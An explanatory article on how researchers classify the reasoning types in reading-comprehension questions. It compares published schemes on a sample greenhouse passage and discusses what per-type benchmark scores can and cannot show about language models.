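# Types of reasoning in reading-comprehension questions: how they are classified and what the classifications show

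## What reading-comprehension questions test

A reading-comprehension test gives a reader a text and asks questions about it. Teachers have long set such tests for pupils. Since about 2013, researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds computer systems for handling human language, have written many for machines. Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, surveyed 60 English collections published by the end of 2020. Twenty-three take texts from Wikipedia, and 37 relied on crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online.

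A reading-comprehension item consists of a passage, a question about it, and the answer or answer options. A benchmark is a fixed set of items on which researchers score and compare models. In *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) call most reading-comprehension questions probing questions, because the writer already knows the answer and wants to find out whether someone else can get it. People who type a question into a search engine don't know the answer, and they tend to ask simpler questions because they don't expect the engine to handle hard ones. A test writer can target a particular skill, so some questions only ask the reader to find a phrase, while others ask for a cause, an order of events or a character's mistaken belief. A reasoning type is a label for the inference an item demands, and a scheme is a set of such labels with definitions.

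The format of the answer limits what a tester can ask. In span extraction, the answer is a stretch of the passage, and the model has to mark where it begins and ends. The standard example is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains more than 100,000 questions collected from crowdworkers on Wikipedia articles. Researchers can score answers easily, either by requiring an exact match or by computing F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer belongs to the right one) and recall (how much of the right answer the model produced). If the right answer is "her tomato seedlings dead" and the model returns "tomato seedlings dead", precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. Rogers and colleagues point out that span extraction makes it hard to ask about an author's intentions or anything else the passage leaves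 unstated, because the answer must already be in the text.

Multiple choice removes that restriction. The tester writes both the right answer and the wrong ones, so a question can be about something that appears nowhere in the passage, and the tester controls which mistakes readers can make. Good wrong answers are hard to write, though, and a question measures very little if readers can dismiss them at a glance. Other formats include yes/no questions, sentences with a gap to fill, and free answers. Free answers are the most natural format but the hardest to score, since one question may have many acceptable answers.

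Results on reading-comprehension tests are usually reported as a single accuracy score, whatever the format. On ordinary exam reading, that score no longer separates the strongest models. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 42 language models 793 four-option reading questions from Cambridge English exams. Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, answered 41.0% correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 64.3%, GPT-4o 90.2%, GPT-5 96.1% and GPT-5.5 96.2%. GPT-5.5 missed 30 questions, one fewer than GPT-5. Its accuracy score alone is not enough to tell whether those 30 questions all tested tone, were spread across every question type, or had faulty answer keys.

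Lower average scores can also hide differences that matter when choosing between models. On MRCEval (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a reading benchmark that sorts its items into 13 skills, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 59.3% and Qwen-max 59.4%. These averages are low partly because Ma and colleagues kept only items that at least one of three smaller models had failed. On 200 items whose passage does not contain an answer, Gemini correctly recognised this 170 times and Qwen 129 times. But on 200 items that require combining facts from several places, Gemini got 138 right and Qwen 185.

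Models with similar scores can also answer differently on tests other than reading comprehension. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on *BIG-Bench Hard*, a collection of 5,761 reasoning puzzles, a difference of seven items. One did better on the order of adjectives and the other on logical deduction about three objects. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models that all scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across 14 disciplines, and found that pairs of them gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions.

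### The greenhouse passage

A short passage shows what the different questions demand:

> On Friday evening Lena left the greenhouse door open. The temperature fell below zero overnight, and on Saturday morning she found her tomato seedlings dead. She told her brother that the heater had failed. He drove into town and bought a new one.

| Type | Question | Answer | What the reader adds |
|---|---|---|---|
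| Factual | What did Lena find on Saturday morning? | Her tomato seedlings dead | Nothing: the passage gives the answer in nearly the same words |
| Causal | Why did the seedlings die? | Freezing air came in through the open door | A link between two sentences, and the knowledge that frost kills tomato plants |
| Temporal | When did the seedlings die? | Between Friday evening and Saturday morning | A time for the death, since the passage dates only the discovery |
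| Counterfactual | Would the seedlings have lived if Lena had shut the door? | Probably | A changed Friday evening, and what would have followed from it |
| Motive | Why did Lena blame the heater? | Probably to hide her own mistake | A goal that makes sense of her remark |
| Belief | What does her brother think killed the seedlings? | The failure of the heater | A separate account of what he has heard and what he does not know |
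| Implication | Did the brother need to buy a new heater? | Probably not | A conclusion that the passage suggests but never gives |
| Lesson | What might a reader learn from the story? | Hiding a mistake can cost other people time and money | A general statement without Lena, the greenhouse or the heater |

Only the factual question has an answer stated in the passage. The others require the reader to add something, and much of it is world knowledge, meaning what a reader knows before reading, such as that open doors let in cold air or that people sometimes cover up their errors. Psychologists call the resulting mental picture of events, people, places and causes the situation model. According to the theory that Rogers and colleagues summarise, readers build this model as they read, placing people and objects in it and filling in the order and causes of events.

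Some of the answers are more certain than others. Three include "probably" because, given the passage, the heater could really have failed on the same night, or Lena could have sincerely thought it did. Even the temporal answer assumes that the seedlings were alive on Friday, which is reasonable but unstated.

### Wording, answer and inference

A label on a question can describe its wording, the kind of answer it calls for, or the inference that takes the reader from the passage to the answer. Questions with different wording can require the same inference, as do "Why did the seedlings die?", "What killed the seedlings?" and "How did the seedlings come to die?" The same opening word can also introduce questions that require different reasoning. "What did Lena leave open?" can be answered from the first sentence, but "What does her brother think killed the seedlings?" requires readers to separate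 what he knows from what they know.

The type of answer is also a poor guide to the inference a question requires. "Who bought a heater?" and "Who was to blame for the dead seedlings?" both have a person as the answer. A reader can answer the first by working out whom "he" refers to, but the second requires tracing a chain of causes and judging responsibility. The answer format is a poor guide too. If "Why did the seedlings die?" is a span-extraction item, a model has to choose between two plausible spans, "Lena left the greenhouse door open" and "the heater had failed". That choice takes causal inference, even though the model can copy the answer from the text.

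Researchers still often sort questions by their opening words because a program can count these words in minutes, while labelling inferences requires an expert to read every question. Dzendzik and colleagues counted the opening words of about 6.8 million questions across the 60 datasets in their survey, excluding gap-filling questions.

| Opening of the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Yes/no openings | 33.1% |
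| What | 22.5% |
| How | 7.0% |
| Who, whose | 5.9% |
| Which | 4.2% |
| Where | 2.3% |
| When | 2.1% |
| Why | 1.5% |
| Other | 21.6% |

The total counts individual questions, so very large datasets dominate it, and single benchmarks look quite different from the total. In CosmosQA, which asks about everyday narratives from blogs, more than half the questions begin with "what" and another 34.2% with "why". In DROP, which tests arithmetic over Wikipedia paragraphs, 60.4% begin with phrases such as "how many" or "how old".

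Dzendzik and colleagues conclude only that "why", "when" and "where" questions are scarce. The 1.5% figure does not establish that causal questions are scarce too, because any number of the "what" questions may ask for a cause. Rogers and colleagues, who cite the 22.5% figure, object that first words characterise the answers but not the process by which a reader reaches them. They also find first words a crude guide to the answers, since "what" can ask for a property (what colour), a place (what country) or a time (what day).

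Comparisons of opening words with hand-made labels support the objection that opening words are a poor guide to question type, with "why" as the one exception. In *What makes a question inquisitive?*, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2022) had experts sort 1,550 questions that people had asked while reading news articles. "What" was the most common opening in five of the seven categories, including definitions, background and requests for more detail, so it hardly helps to identify the category. "Why" matched its category much more closely, opening 396 of the 443 questions that asked for explanations, though this is partly because the category's definition mentions the word "why". In *Controllable Open-ended Question Generation with A New Question Type Ontology*, Cao and Wang (2021) show that questions with different openings can also belong to the same type: "How do you get a teenager out of a gang?"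 and "What is the best way to get teenagers out of gangs?" both ask for a procedure. They labelled 4,959 questions using ten types, such as cause, consequence and comparison, instead of question words.

Even the word "why" does not always show which inference a question requires. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (2020) does not label a "why" question causal if the passage gives the reason in a "because" clause. If the greenhouse passage had ended "the seedlings died because the door was open", the causal question in the table above would have been factual, with the same wording. "Why" also leaves open what kind of reason the tester wants. *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) therefore treats every "why" question as asking why one thing happened rather than another. The heater passage explains why the brother bought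 a heater rather than nothing (he thought the old one was broken), but not why he bought one rather than repairing the old one.

Some published label sets mix types of answer with types of reasoning. *QuALITY* (2021), a benchmark of questions on long texts, uses 15 categories to describe a sample of its questions. "Person" and "event" largely describe the answer, while "why/reason" describes how the reader reaches it. Nearly a third of the sampled questions fell under two or more categories, as expected, since a question can ask for a person and also require causal reasoning. The answer to one *QuALITY* question, "Who seems to have the least to hide in the text?", is a name, but the reader must weigh everyone's conduct to find it.

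### Two uses for a label

Researchers use reasoning types in two ways. One is to describe what a benchmark contains. *Possible Stories* (2022), a set of questions about short stories with several possible endings, labels 70 of its questions by hand with nine reasoning types and separately marks whether each one requires counterfactual reasoning. Many do, although more than half of the questions in the full set begin with "what", which makes it look like a test of plain content. Such a description helps prospective users judge whether the benchmark covers the skill they care about. A modest sample is enough for this purpose, and an occasional wrong label does little harm.

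The other use is to find where a model fails by scoring each type separately, as Ma and colleagues did for Gemini and Qwen. *Possible Stories* compares easy and hard questions for the same purpose. Questions about characters' motives and reactions were more common among the hard ones, but with only 30 labelled questions on each side, the finding is at best suggestive. *Storyline Trees* (2026) applies the method to a system that answers questions about whole novels. Each question in its test set, NovelQA, has one label for the aspect of the story it asks about, such as plot, setting or meaning, and another for how widely the evidence is spread through the book. The labels serve only to sort the system's successes and errors afterwards, and the system never receives them while it searches or answers, since they could act as hints.

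Using reasoning labels to diagnose a model's weaknesses, rather than just to describe questions, assumes that a model that gets a causal question wrong got the causal step wrong, and that a model that gets it right took that step instead of exploiting a surface cue. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) gives reason to doubt the first assumption, since about 44% of the model errors it analyzed had only a weak connection to reasoning and looked more like technical slips, such as a miscalculation, a miscount or a missing required element. Luo and colleagues found that errors can also depend on where the correct answer appears among the options. Two versions of one small model scored within four items of each other on a 250-item task about humorous changes to names, but one was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. If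 the correct answers to a benchmark's causal questions were mostly A, the first version would look better at causal reasoning.

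## The main schemes for sorting questions

The oldest list that researchers still build on comes from work on a computer program. In the 1970s Wendy Lehnert, a computer scientist at Yale University, wrote QUALM, which answered questions about short stories. The program had to settle what kind of answer a question called for before it could search for one, and the words alone were no safe guide. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a yes/no question, but nobody who asks it wants to hear "yes". Lehnert's list of 1978 has thirteen categories. Each has an example here that fits the greenhouse passage:

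| Lehnert's category | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal antecedent | What killed the seedlings? |
| Causal consequent | What happened as a result of the open door? |
| Goal orientation | For what purpose did the brother drive into town? |
| Enablement | What allowed the cold air to get in? |
| Instrumental/procedural | How did the brother get to town? |
| Expectational | Why didn't Lena shut the door? |
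| Judgmental | What should Lena do now? |
| Verification | Did the seedlings die? |
| Disjunctive | Was it the door or the heater? |
| Concept completion | What did the brother buy? |
| Feature specification | What kind of seedlings were they? |
| Quantification | How many heaters did he buy? |
| Request | Could you close the door? |

Six of the thirteen categories concern causes, goals or means, and none is specifically for time. "When did Lena find the seedlings?" counts as concept completion, as does "What did the brother buy?", because both ask for a missing piece of an event. This grouping suits a program that looks up answers in a record of the story, but it is useless to a tester who wants to know whether a reader can order events. Education researchers later added categories such as definition and comparison, and ranked the full list from shallow questions (verification, concept completion)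 to deep ones (causes, goals, judgements).

Psychologists have instead asked what readers infer when nobody questions them. In *Constructing Inferences During Narrative Text Comprehension*, Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994) distinguish thirteen classes of inference that a story may prompt. Two hold the sentences together by identifying what a pronoun refers to and what role a noun plays in its sentence. Two explain events by supplying a cause or the larger goal behind an action. The others concern the theme, a character's emotional reaction, the consequences of an event, the particular thing that a general noun stands for, the instrument of an action, its smaller steps, background states, the reader's own emotion and the author's intent.

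According to their theory, readers search for meaning, so they routinely make some of these inferences but not others. Readers of the greenhouse passage will normally work out why the seedlings died, because that explains what Lena found, but few will work out what vehicle the brother drove. A tester can ask about either, so a set of question types may include inferences that ordinary reading does not call for.

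Rolf Zwaan and colleagues proposed a much shorter list in 1995. They held that readers compare each new event with the situation model on five dimensions: time, place, protagonist, cause and intention. When the brother drives into town, the place and the protagonist change, but the event is still causally linked to Lena's remark. *Discourse Comprehension* (Graesser, Millis and Zwaan, 1997) separates three levels, from shallowest to deepest: the surface code, which is the exact wording; the textbase, which is the set of propositions the text states; and the situation model.

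School tests sort questions by how far the reader has to go beyond the text, whatever the question is about. PIRLS, an international study of ten-year-olds' reading, divided its 2021 assessment among four processes: retrieving stated information (20%), making straightforward inferences (30%), interpreting and integrating ideas (30%), and evaluating content and textual elements (20%). The 2026 framework for NAEP, the national assessment of American pupils, also has four levels: locate and recall, integrate and interpret, analyse and evaluate, and use and apply. The last requires pupils to do something new with what they have read. A "why" question can belong to almost any of these levels, depending on how much the passage states.

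### Lists of skills

Researchers who test machines have used both ideas, the kind of content and the kind of mental work, and often within one list. bAbI, which Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook released in 2015, is the purest example of sorting by mental work. A small simulation moves characters around and has them pick things up, and a program turns the result into sentences and questions. A typical passage might state that Daniel took the milk and then went to the garden, and the question would be where the milk is. There are twenty tasks:

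- finding one, two or three supporting facts, and handling relations between two or three things;
- yes/no questions, counting, lists, negation, conjunction and uncertain knowledge;
- simple and compound coreference, that is, working out whom or what a word refers to;
- time, position, size and path-finding;
- deduction, induction and characters' motivations.

Each bAbI task has its own generating rule, so the label of an item is not in dispute. But the generated stories use a tiny vocabulary and are unlike anything a person would write.

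Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa (2017), in *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, kept the idea of separate skills but looked for them in questions that people had written. They based their approach on unit testing, in which software engineers check each component of a program by itself. They drew up ten skills from tasks that language-processing researchers were already working on, such as resolving pronouns and recognising how sentences connect. A question may need any number of these skills, or none if a single sentence answers it by a simple rule.

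They illustrate this with a short text in which John has a sister named Sylvia and was annoyed because his sister ate his cake. "Why was John annoyed?" requires one skill, understanding a causal relation. If the question has "irritated" in place of "annoyed", the reader also needs commonsense reasoning to match the two words. If the expected answer is "Because Sylvia ate his cake", the reader also needs coreference resolution to recognise that Sylvia and the sister are the same person. All three versions are about the same event and differ only in how closely the wording of the question and answer matches the passage.

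The weak spot of the ten was "commonsense reasoning", which could cover nearly anything. Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, replaced it with four skills:

- ellipsis, which is recognising information that the text leaves out;
- bridging, which uses knowledge of words and grammar;
- elaboration, which uses general knowledge;
- meta-knowledge, which concerns the writer, the reader or the genre.

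Knowing that a seedling is a plant counts as bridging, and knowing that frost kills tomato plants counts as elaboration. The remaining nine skills are object tracking, mathematical reasoning, coreference resolution, logical reasoning, analogy, causal relations, spatiotemporal relations, complex clauses and punctuation. The annotators saw the passage, the question and the correct answer together, picked out the relevant sentences, and then chose the skills. The labels therefore describe what it takes to see that the passage supports a given answer. They don't cover finding the answer, which may be most of the difficulty when the passage is long.

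The fullest inventory is the one that Schlegel and colleagues set out in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*. They borrowed from several fields. Research on science exams suggested temporal, spatial and causal reasoning, and also reasoning by exclusion, where the reader can only reach an answer by ruling out the others. Work on translating questions into database queries suggested four operations:

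- bridge, which joins sentences through something they both mention;
- constraint, which picks the one thing that satisfies a condition;
- comparison of properties;
- intersection, which finds what two things have in common.

Schlegel and colleagues also added labels for arithmetic (addition, subtraction, ordering, counting and other operations) and for the logic of particular words, such as "not", "every", "if" and "or". An item can have several of these labels, but if the passage states the answer directly, the item gets only "retrieval". Separate sets of labels cover the background knowledge an item requires, the grammatical differences between the question and the supporting sentences, and whether the official answer is debatable or wrong. Most other schemes have no way to mark an item as faulty, so a model's failure on a faulty item would count against its reasoning. Schlegel and colleagues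 tried the scheme on 50 items from each of six datasets.

Ma and colleagues' MRCEval (2025) sorts thirteen skills into three levels. The levels follow an old proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy that a machine should first understand the facts in a text, then bring in general information about the world, and then reason from both. The first level covers understanding entities, relations and events, and includes three tests of whether a model stays faithful to the passage when the passage contradicts common knowledge, lacks the answer or is inconsistent. The second covers commonsense, world and specialist knowledge. The third covers logical, arithmetic, temporal and multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from several places.

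Ma and colleagues took the items for each skill from one existing dataset, such as SQuAD for entities, DROP for arithmetic, and PubMedQA (questions on biomedical abstracts) for specialist knowledge. This saved them from labelling individual questions, but it means the effect of a skill can't be separated from the effect of its source dataset. A model that does badly on "domain knowledge" may lack medical knowledge, or it may have trouble with the way abstracts are written. The commonsense skill may also combine several kinds of reasoning, because all its items come from CosmosQA, in which the dataset's creators found seven.

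### Types for question writers

Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) designed *COSMOS QA* to have questions that a reader could not answer by copying from the passage. They showed crowdworkers paragraphs from personal blogs and suggested four kinds of question, though workers could also write others: the causes of an event, its effects, plausible facts about a person or thing, and what might happen if an event did or did not take place. The writer of one paragraph needs someone to dress them every morning. The question asks for a possible reason, and the right option is a physical disability, which the paragraph never mentions.

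Once the collection was complete, Huang and colleagues took 500 answerable questions and sorted them by hand:

| Type | Meaning | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-/post-condition | Cause or effect of an event | 27.2% |
| Situational fact | Something the description allows the reader to infer | 23.8% |
| Motivation | Intention or purpose | 16.0% |
| Reaction | How people or objects may respond | 13.2% |
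| Other | Cultural norms, for example | 12.6% |
| Temporal events | What may happen before or after | 12.4% |
| Counterfactual | What might happen under a changed condition | 4.4% |

The shares add up to 109.6%, even though 6.2% of the questions needed no commonsense, so some questions must have more than one label. Counterfactuals were one of the four types suggested to the workers but made up less than 5% of the questions they wrote. Questions about motives and reactions were common, although the instructions never named them as separate types. The instructions had also put "what may happen before or after" under effects, but the later sorting made it a separate type alongside one for causes and effects, so a question like "What might Lena do next?" could go into either.

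In *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020) set out to prevent this imbalance. Their dataset, QuAIL, has about 15,000 questions on 800 texts of 300 to 350 words, with 200 texts each from fiction, political news, blogs and personal stories on the website Quora. Two workers read each text, and each wrote nine questions, one per type. Workers had to be able to ask every type of question about any text in any genre, which ruled out many candidate types, and the researchers settled on the final nine after much trial and error.

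QuAIL, a dataset by Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, sorts questions into nine types. Three can in principle be answered from the text: facts, the order of events, and the identity of characters. Five also need world knowledge: causes, the properties of characters, their belief states, what happens after the text ends, and how long events last. The ninth type is unanswerable questions, for which neither the text nor world knowledge favours any option. Every question includes the option "not enough information", so a reader must also decide whether it can be answered from the text, with world knowledge, or not at all.

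The boundaries between some types are unclear. The main text of the paper lists causality among the types that need world knowledge, but a footnote places it close to the text-based types, and the sample items mark it as text-based. The character identity type started as coreference, but workers asked to write questions about pronouns often wrote simple "who" questions, so the type was given a broader name. "Belief states" is also broad. One sample question, on a story about hunters, asks who was concerned about his companions' injuries, which is as much about feeling as belief.

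For three of the four genres, a program checked that each question contained one of 10 to 20 keywords for its type. For example, a question on the order of events had to include a word such as "before", "after" or "when". The check made it practical to collect equal numbers of each type. It also tied the types to particular words, so a model that handles "before" badly for some other reason would appear weak at temporal reasoning.

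### Labels for finished questions

For most datasets, researchers define the question types after the questions are written, by reading a sample and seeing what it contains. *QuALITY*, for example, prescribed no types and told its writers to aim for questions that were hard for someone skimming the text. Two of its researchers then labelled each of 500 questions, using the question and the answer options but not reading the full texts, which run to thousands of words. They settled disagreements by discussion.

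Their fifteen categories are description (33.2% of the sample), why/reason (31.2%), symbolism/interpretation (27.8%), how/method, event, person, not/except, relation, entity, finish the phrase, location, numeric, object, what if, and duration. The last twelve each cover less than a tenth of the questions. "How do you think Meredith feels about the rest of the crew?" has three labels because it asks for a description of feelings, requires interpreting them, and concerns a relation between characters. Since labels overlap, you can't add up the scores for the fifteen types to get the total, and a hard question with three labels lowers three scores.

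The question types in *Possible Stories* follow from its unusual format. Crowdworkers read a four-sentence story and wrote new endings for it, and each item offers the original ending alongside three of the new ones. In one story, Cindy puts up a short fence to protect her seedlings from groundhogs. Four endings are possible: the groundhogs climb over it, something else eats the vegetables, spikes on the fence work, or Cindy has a good harvest. The question adds a condition that determines the answer, for instance by asking for the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops.

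To label such questions, the researchers started from CosmosQA's seven types and QuAIL's nine and merged them into five: condition (an "if" in the question), causality, temporal, character (emotions, motives and reactions) and factoid. They then added abstraction (a lesson, conclusion or summary), implication (what an ending implies or paraphrases) and perception (how the ending strikes a reader, such as the most moral or most tragic one). They split a ninth type, fictional, off from condition for situations that most people would consider impossible in the real world. They concede that there is rarely a consensus on reasoning types, and their own examples show how much the label depends on phrasing. Two of their questions require the reader to judge how an event makes someone feel, but "What outcome would be most upsetting to Ben?" is labeled character and "Which answer implies Bob was pleased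 with his performance?" is labeled implication.

NovelQA, a set of questions about whole novels, avoids some of this trouble by labelling each question separately for aspect and evidence. The aspects are character, plot, setting, relation, meaning, span and times (how often something happens). The evidence may be in one place, spread over several places, or a small detail that is easy to miss. A plot question can have any of these three kinds of evidence, so a researcher can see whether a model does badly on plots or on scattered evidence.

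### Where the lists overlap

The two tables below compare eight schemes using the same rows. The first covers lists of skills, and the second covers lists made for questions about stories and other long texts. A dash means the scheme has no separate label for that row, so an annotator would have to use a broader one.

| What the item calls for | bAbI | Sugawara and colleagues, thirteen skills | Schlegel and colleagues | MRCEval |
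|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated answer | Single supporting fact | – | Retrieval | Entity, relation and event facts |
| Facts from several places | Two or three supporting facts | – | Bridge | Multi-hop reasoning |
| Whom a word refers to | Basic and compound coreference | Coreference resolution | Coreference | – |
| Counting or arithmetic | Counting | Mathematical reasoning | Five arithmetic labels | Arithmetic reasoning |
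| Cause | – | Causal relation | Causal | – |
| Time | Time reasoning | Spatiotemporal relation | Temporal | Temporal reasoning |
| An "if" condition | – | Logical reasoning, in part | Conditional | – |
| Motive or feeling | Agent's motivations | – | – | – |
| Belief | – | – | – | – |
| Implication or lesson | – | Meta-knowledge, in part | – | – |
| Recognising that there is no answer | Indefinite knowledge, in part | – | Unanswerable | Unanswerable |

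| What the item calls for | CosmosQA | QuAIL | *QuALITY* | *Possible Stories* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated answer | – | Factual | Person, object and location, in part | Factoid |
| Facts from several places | – | – | – | – |
| Whom a word refers to | – | Character identity | – | – |
| Counting or arithmetic | – | – | Numeric | – |
| Cause | Pre-/post-condition | Causality | Why/reason | Causality |
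| Time | Temporal events | Temporal order, duration, subsequent state | Duration | Temporal |
| An "if" condition | Counterfactual | – | What if | Condition, fictional |
| Motive or feeling | Motivation, reaction | Belief states, in part | – | Character |
| Belief | – | Belief states | – | – |
| Implication or lesson | Situational fact | Character properties, in part | Symbolism/interpretation | Implication, abstraction |
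| Recognising that there is no answer | – | Unanswerable | – | – |

Three of the four skill lists have no type for motives, probably because their makers drew on tasks and datasets that had little to do with characters. The lists for stories include little on arithmetic or on combining scattered facts. Only QuAIL has a type for beliefs, so good scores on all the other benchmarks in the tables would not show whether a model can keep track of who knows what.

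Skills in the same row don't always mean the same thing, either. The clearest case is the causal row, where Sugawara and colleagues include only causality expressed by explicit words such as "because", which Schlegel and colleagues count as retrieval. Sugawara and colleagues use "bridging" to mean using knowledge of words and grammar, while Schlegel and colleagues use "bridge" to mean joining facts. I left MRCEval's "counterfactual" skill out of the "if" row because it concerns passages with altered facts and contains no "what if" questions.

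### One question under three schemes

The question "Why did Lena blame the heater?" from the greenhouse passage is a motivation question in CosmosQA's list because it asks for a purpose. QuAIL has no type for motives, so the nearest fit is causality, the same type as "Why did the seedlings die?" Under QuALITY's categories, it would be why/reason and very likely symbolism/interpretation too, because the reader has to interpret what Lena is trying to do.

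The choice of scheme changes a model's scores by question type even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model explains the death of the seedlings correctly but gets Lena's remark wrong. With CosmosQA's labels, it scores 100% on causes and effects and 0% on motivation. With QuAIL's, it scores 50% on causality, and the researcher may look for a flaw in its grasp of cause and effect that isn't there. With QuALITY's, it scores 50% on why/reason and 0% on interpretation.

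### Five dimensions instead of one list

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, in the survey that criticised sorting by question words, also object to flat lists. They propose to describe every question on five dimensions at once:

- **Inference** is the logical relation between the evidence and the answer. In deduction the evidence guarantees the answer, and in induction it only makes the answer likely. In abduction the reader works back from an observation to what would best explain it.
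- **Retrieval** covers whether an answer exists and where the reader has to look for it, in the passage or in world knowledge.
- **Input interpretation and manipulation** is the handling of language, numbers and sets, such as resolving a pronoun or adding two figures.
- **World modelling** is the building of a situation model, with its places, times, causes, properties and beliefs.
- **Multi-step reasoning** is the chaining of operations from the other four.

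The question "Why did Lena blame the heater?" then gets a full description instead of a disputed label. The inference is abductive and uncertain. The evidence comes partly from the passage and partly from knowledge of how people behave. The reader needs little linguistic analysis but must infer Lena's goal and what her brother knows, and must reason in several steps. A question such as "John wears white, Mary wears black. Who wears darker clothes?" differs in nearly all these respects. It depends on the meaning of a comparative and on a deduction that is certain.

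Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein describe the dimensions as independent of one another, but some pairs are more independent than others. They define a complex question as one that relies on several facts, and by definition they include any question that combines the passage with world knowledge. Knowing where the evidence comes from therefore sometimes settles whether a question is multi-step. They also admit that every question in a natural language involves many linguistic skills, and that it is unclear whether anyone can reliably tell which are central. With dimensions, annotators don't have to choose between "causal" and "motive", but they have to make five judgements per question instead of one, and they need to be experts.

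They think datasets have neglected the type of inference more than any other dimension, and that annotators could use existing labels to fill in some of it with little effort. Questions about the future are inductive, for example, since no passage guarantees what happens next. Temporal questions could be deductive or inductive, depending on whether the text establishes the order of events or the reader infers it from knowledge of how such events usually unfold.

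### Fixing the content before the questions

The schemes described so far all start from questions and sort them by kind. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz and colleagues argue that this is backwards. They compare the usual practice to training as a sprinter by picking whichever gym exercises seem hard. Some of the exercises will help, but they weren't chosen by working out what a sprinter needs.

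Their complaint applies to every common source of questions. Crowdworkers write about what interests them and skip what seems obvious. Exams for people also skip the obvious, since there is no point in testing pupils on what they all know. Search-engine queries cover only a small part of the documents that researchers later match to them. Programs could generate questions systematically, but most target a form of reasoning, such as multi-hop reasoning. An application such as a legal-aid tool instead needs particular facts, however many inferential steps each one takes.

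Their alternative is a "template of understanding", a set of general questions that a tester fills in for each passage. For stories it has four parts, which Dunietz and colleagues take from Zwaan's dimensions, leaving out the protagonist. Applied to the greenhouse passage, it gives something like this:

| Part | What the reader must be able to say | Greenhouse passage |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where people, things and events are over time | The seedlings are in the greenhouse all night; the brother goes to town and Lena does not go with him, as far as we know |
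| Temporal | What happens in what order, and how long each state lasts | The door is open from Friday evening; the frost comes before the seedlings die; Lena speaks to her brother after finding them |
| Causal | How events and states bring about others | The open door lets in freezing air, which kills the plants |
| Motivational | How beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions | Lena probably wants to hide her mistake; her brother buys a heater because he believes the old one is broken |

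The first entry is an example of what question writers miss without the template. The passage never says that the seedlings were in the greenhouse, and few people would think to ask about it, but the explanation of their death depends on it.

Dunietz and colleagues present the template as a minimum. It leaves out a story's message, its resemblance to other stories and most questions that involve counting, so it doesn't cover the lesson of the greenhouse passage. It covers beliefs only when they lead to action. The brother's mistaken belief counts because he goes to town as a result. If he had gone to bed instead, the motivational part of the template would give a tester little reason to ask about the belief.

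There is also no settled way to score a machine against the template. Trained annotators could write out full answers for each story, called a record of understanding, or untrained people could rank rival answers. Writing the records is slow, even for a short story. The sample story has four short sentences, in which a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and straight back in. The record uses eight linked statements to explain why he came inside instead of staying put, the last being that most dogs prefer not to get rained on.

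## Causal questions

A causal question asks for a cause or an effect of something in the passage. "Why did the seedlings die?" asks for a cause, and "What came of leaving the greenhouse door open?" asks for an effect. The second question is looser, because the open door led to dead plants, Lena's remark about the heater and her brother's trip into town, and any of these would be a fair answer.

### The necessity test

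To decide whether one event in a story caused another, researchers often use a test that Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek applied to whole stories in *Causal Thinking and the Representation of Narrative Events* (1985). The earlier event is necessary for the later one, and counts as a cause, if the later one would not have happened without it, with the other circumstances unchanged. Trabasso and van den Broek found that readers recalled events better, and judged them more important, when the events had many causal connections than when they had few.

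For the greenhouse passage the test gives these results:

| Earlier event | Later event | Without the earlier event | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena leaves the door open | The temperature falls below zero | It falls anyway | No |
| The temperature falls below zero | The seedlings die | They live | Yes |
| Lena leaves the door open | The seedlings die | They probably live | Yes |
| The seedlings die | Lena says the heater failed | She has no loss to explain | Yes |
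| Lena says the heater failed | Her brother buys a new one | He has no reason to | Yes |

In the passage, the open door comes just before the frost, but the night would have been just as cold with the door shut. Both the door and the frost pass the test as causes of the seedlings' death, since neither would have killed them alone. A tester who wants a single answer has to supply a contrast, as Dunietz and colleagues recommend for every "why" question. If the question is why the plants died that night and not on an earlier frosty night, the answer is the door. Suppose Lena had also left the door open on a mild Thursday. If the question is then why the plants survived Thursday but not Friday, the answer is the frost.

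The test also counts as causes some events that nobody would mention. If Lena had never sown the tomatoes, no seedlings would have died, but sowing them is a silly answer to "Why did the seedlings die?" Long causal chains create a similar problem. If the door had been shut, the brother would have stayed at home, so the open door counts as a cause of his buying a heater, but most readers would say he bought it because he thought the old one had broken. If a multiple-choice item offered both answers, both would be correct under the test, although common sense would support only the second.

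The test sometimes misses causes. Suppose the heater did fail that night, and that either an open door or a failed heater was enough to freeze the greenhouse. Shutting the door would not have saved the seedlings, and neither would repairing the heater. The open door and the failed heater therefore both fail the test, although between them they killed the plants. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The passage does not rule it out, so even the simplest causal question about the passage has only a probable answer.

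### Causes, enabling conditions and prevention

Many people would say that the frost killed the seedlings and the open door only let the cold in. The psychologists Phillip Wolff and Grace Song explained this difference in 2003 by what the affected thing tends to do when left alone. A cause works against that tendency, an enabling condition helps it, and prevention blocks it. Seedlings tend to go on living, so the frost causes their death. Cold air tends to flow into a warm greenhouse, so the open door enables it to flow in, and a shut door would have prevented it.

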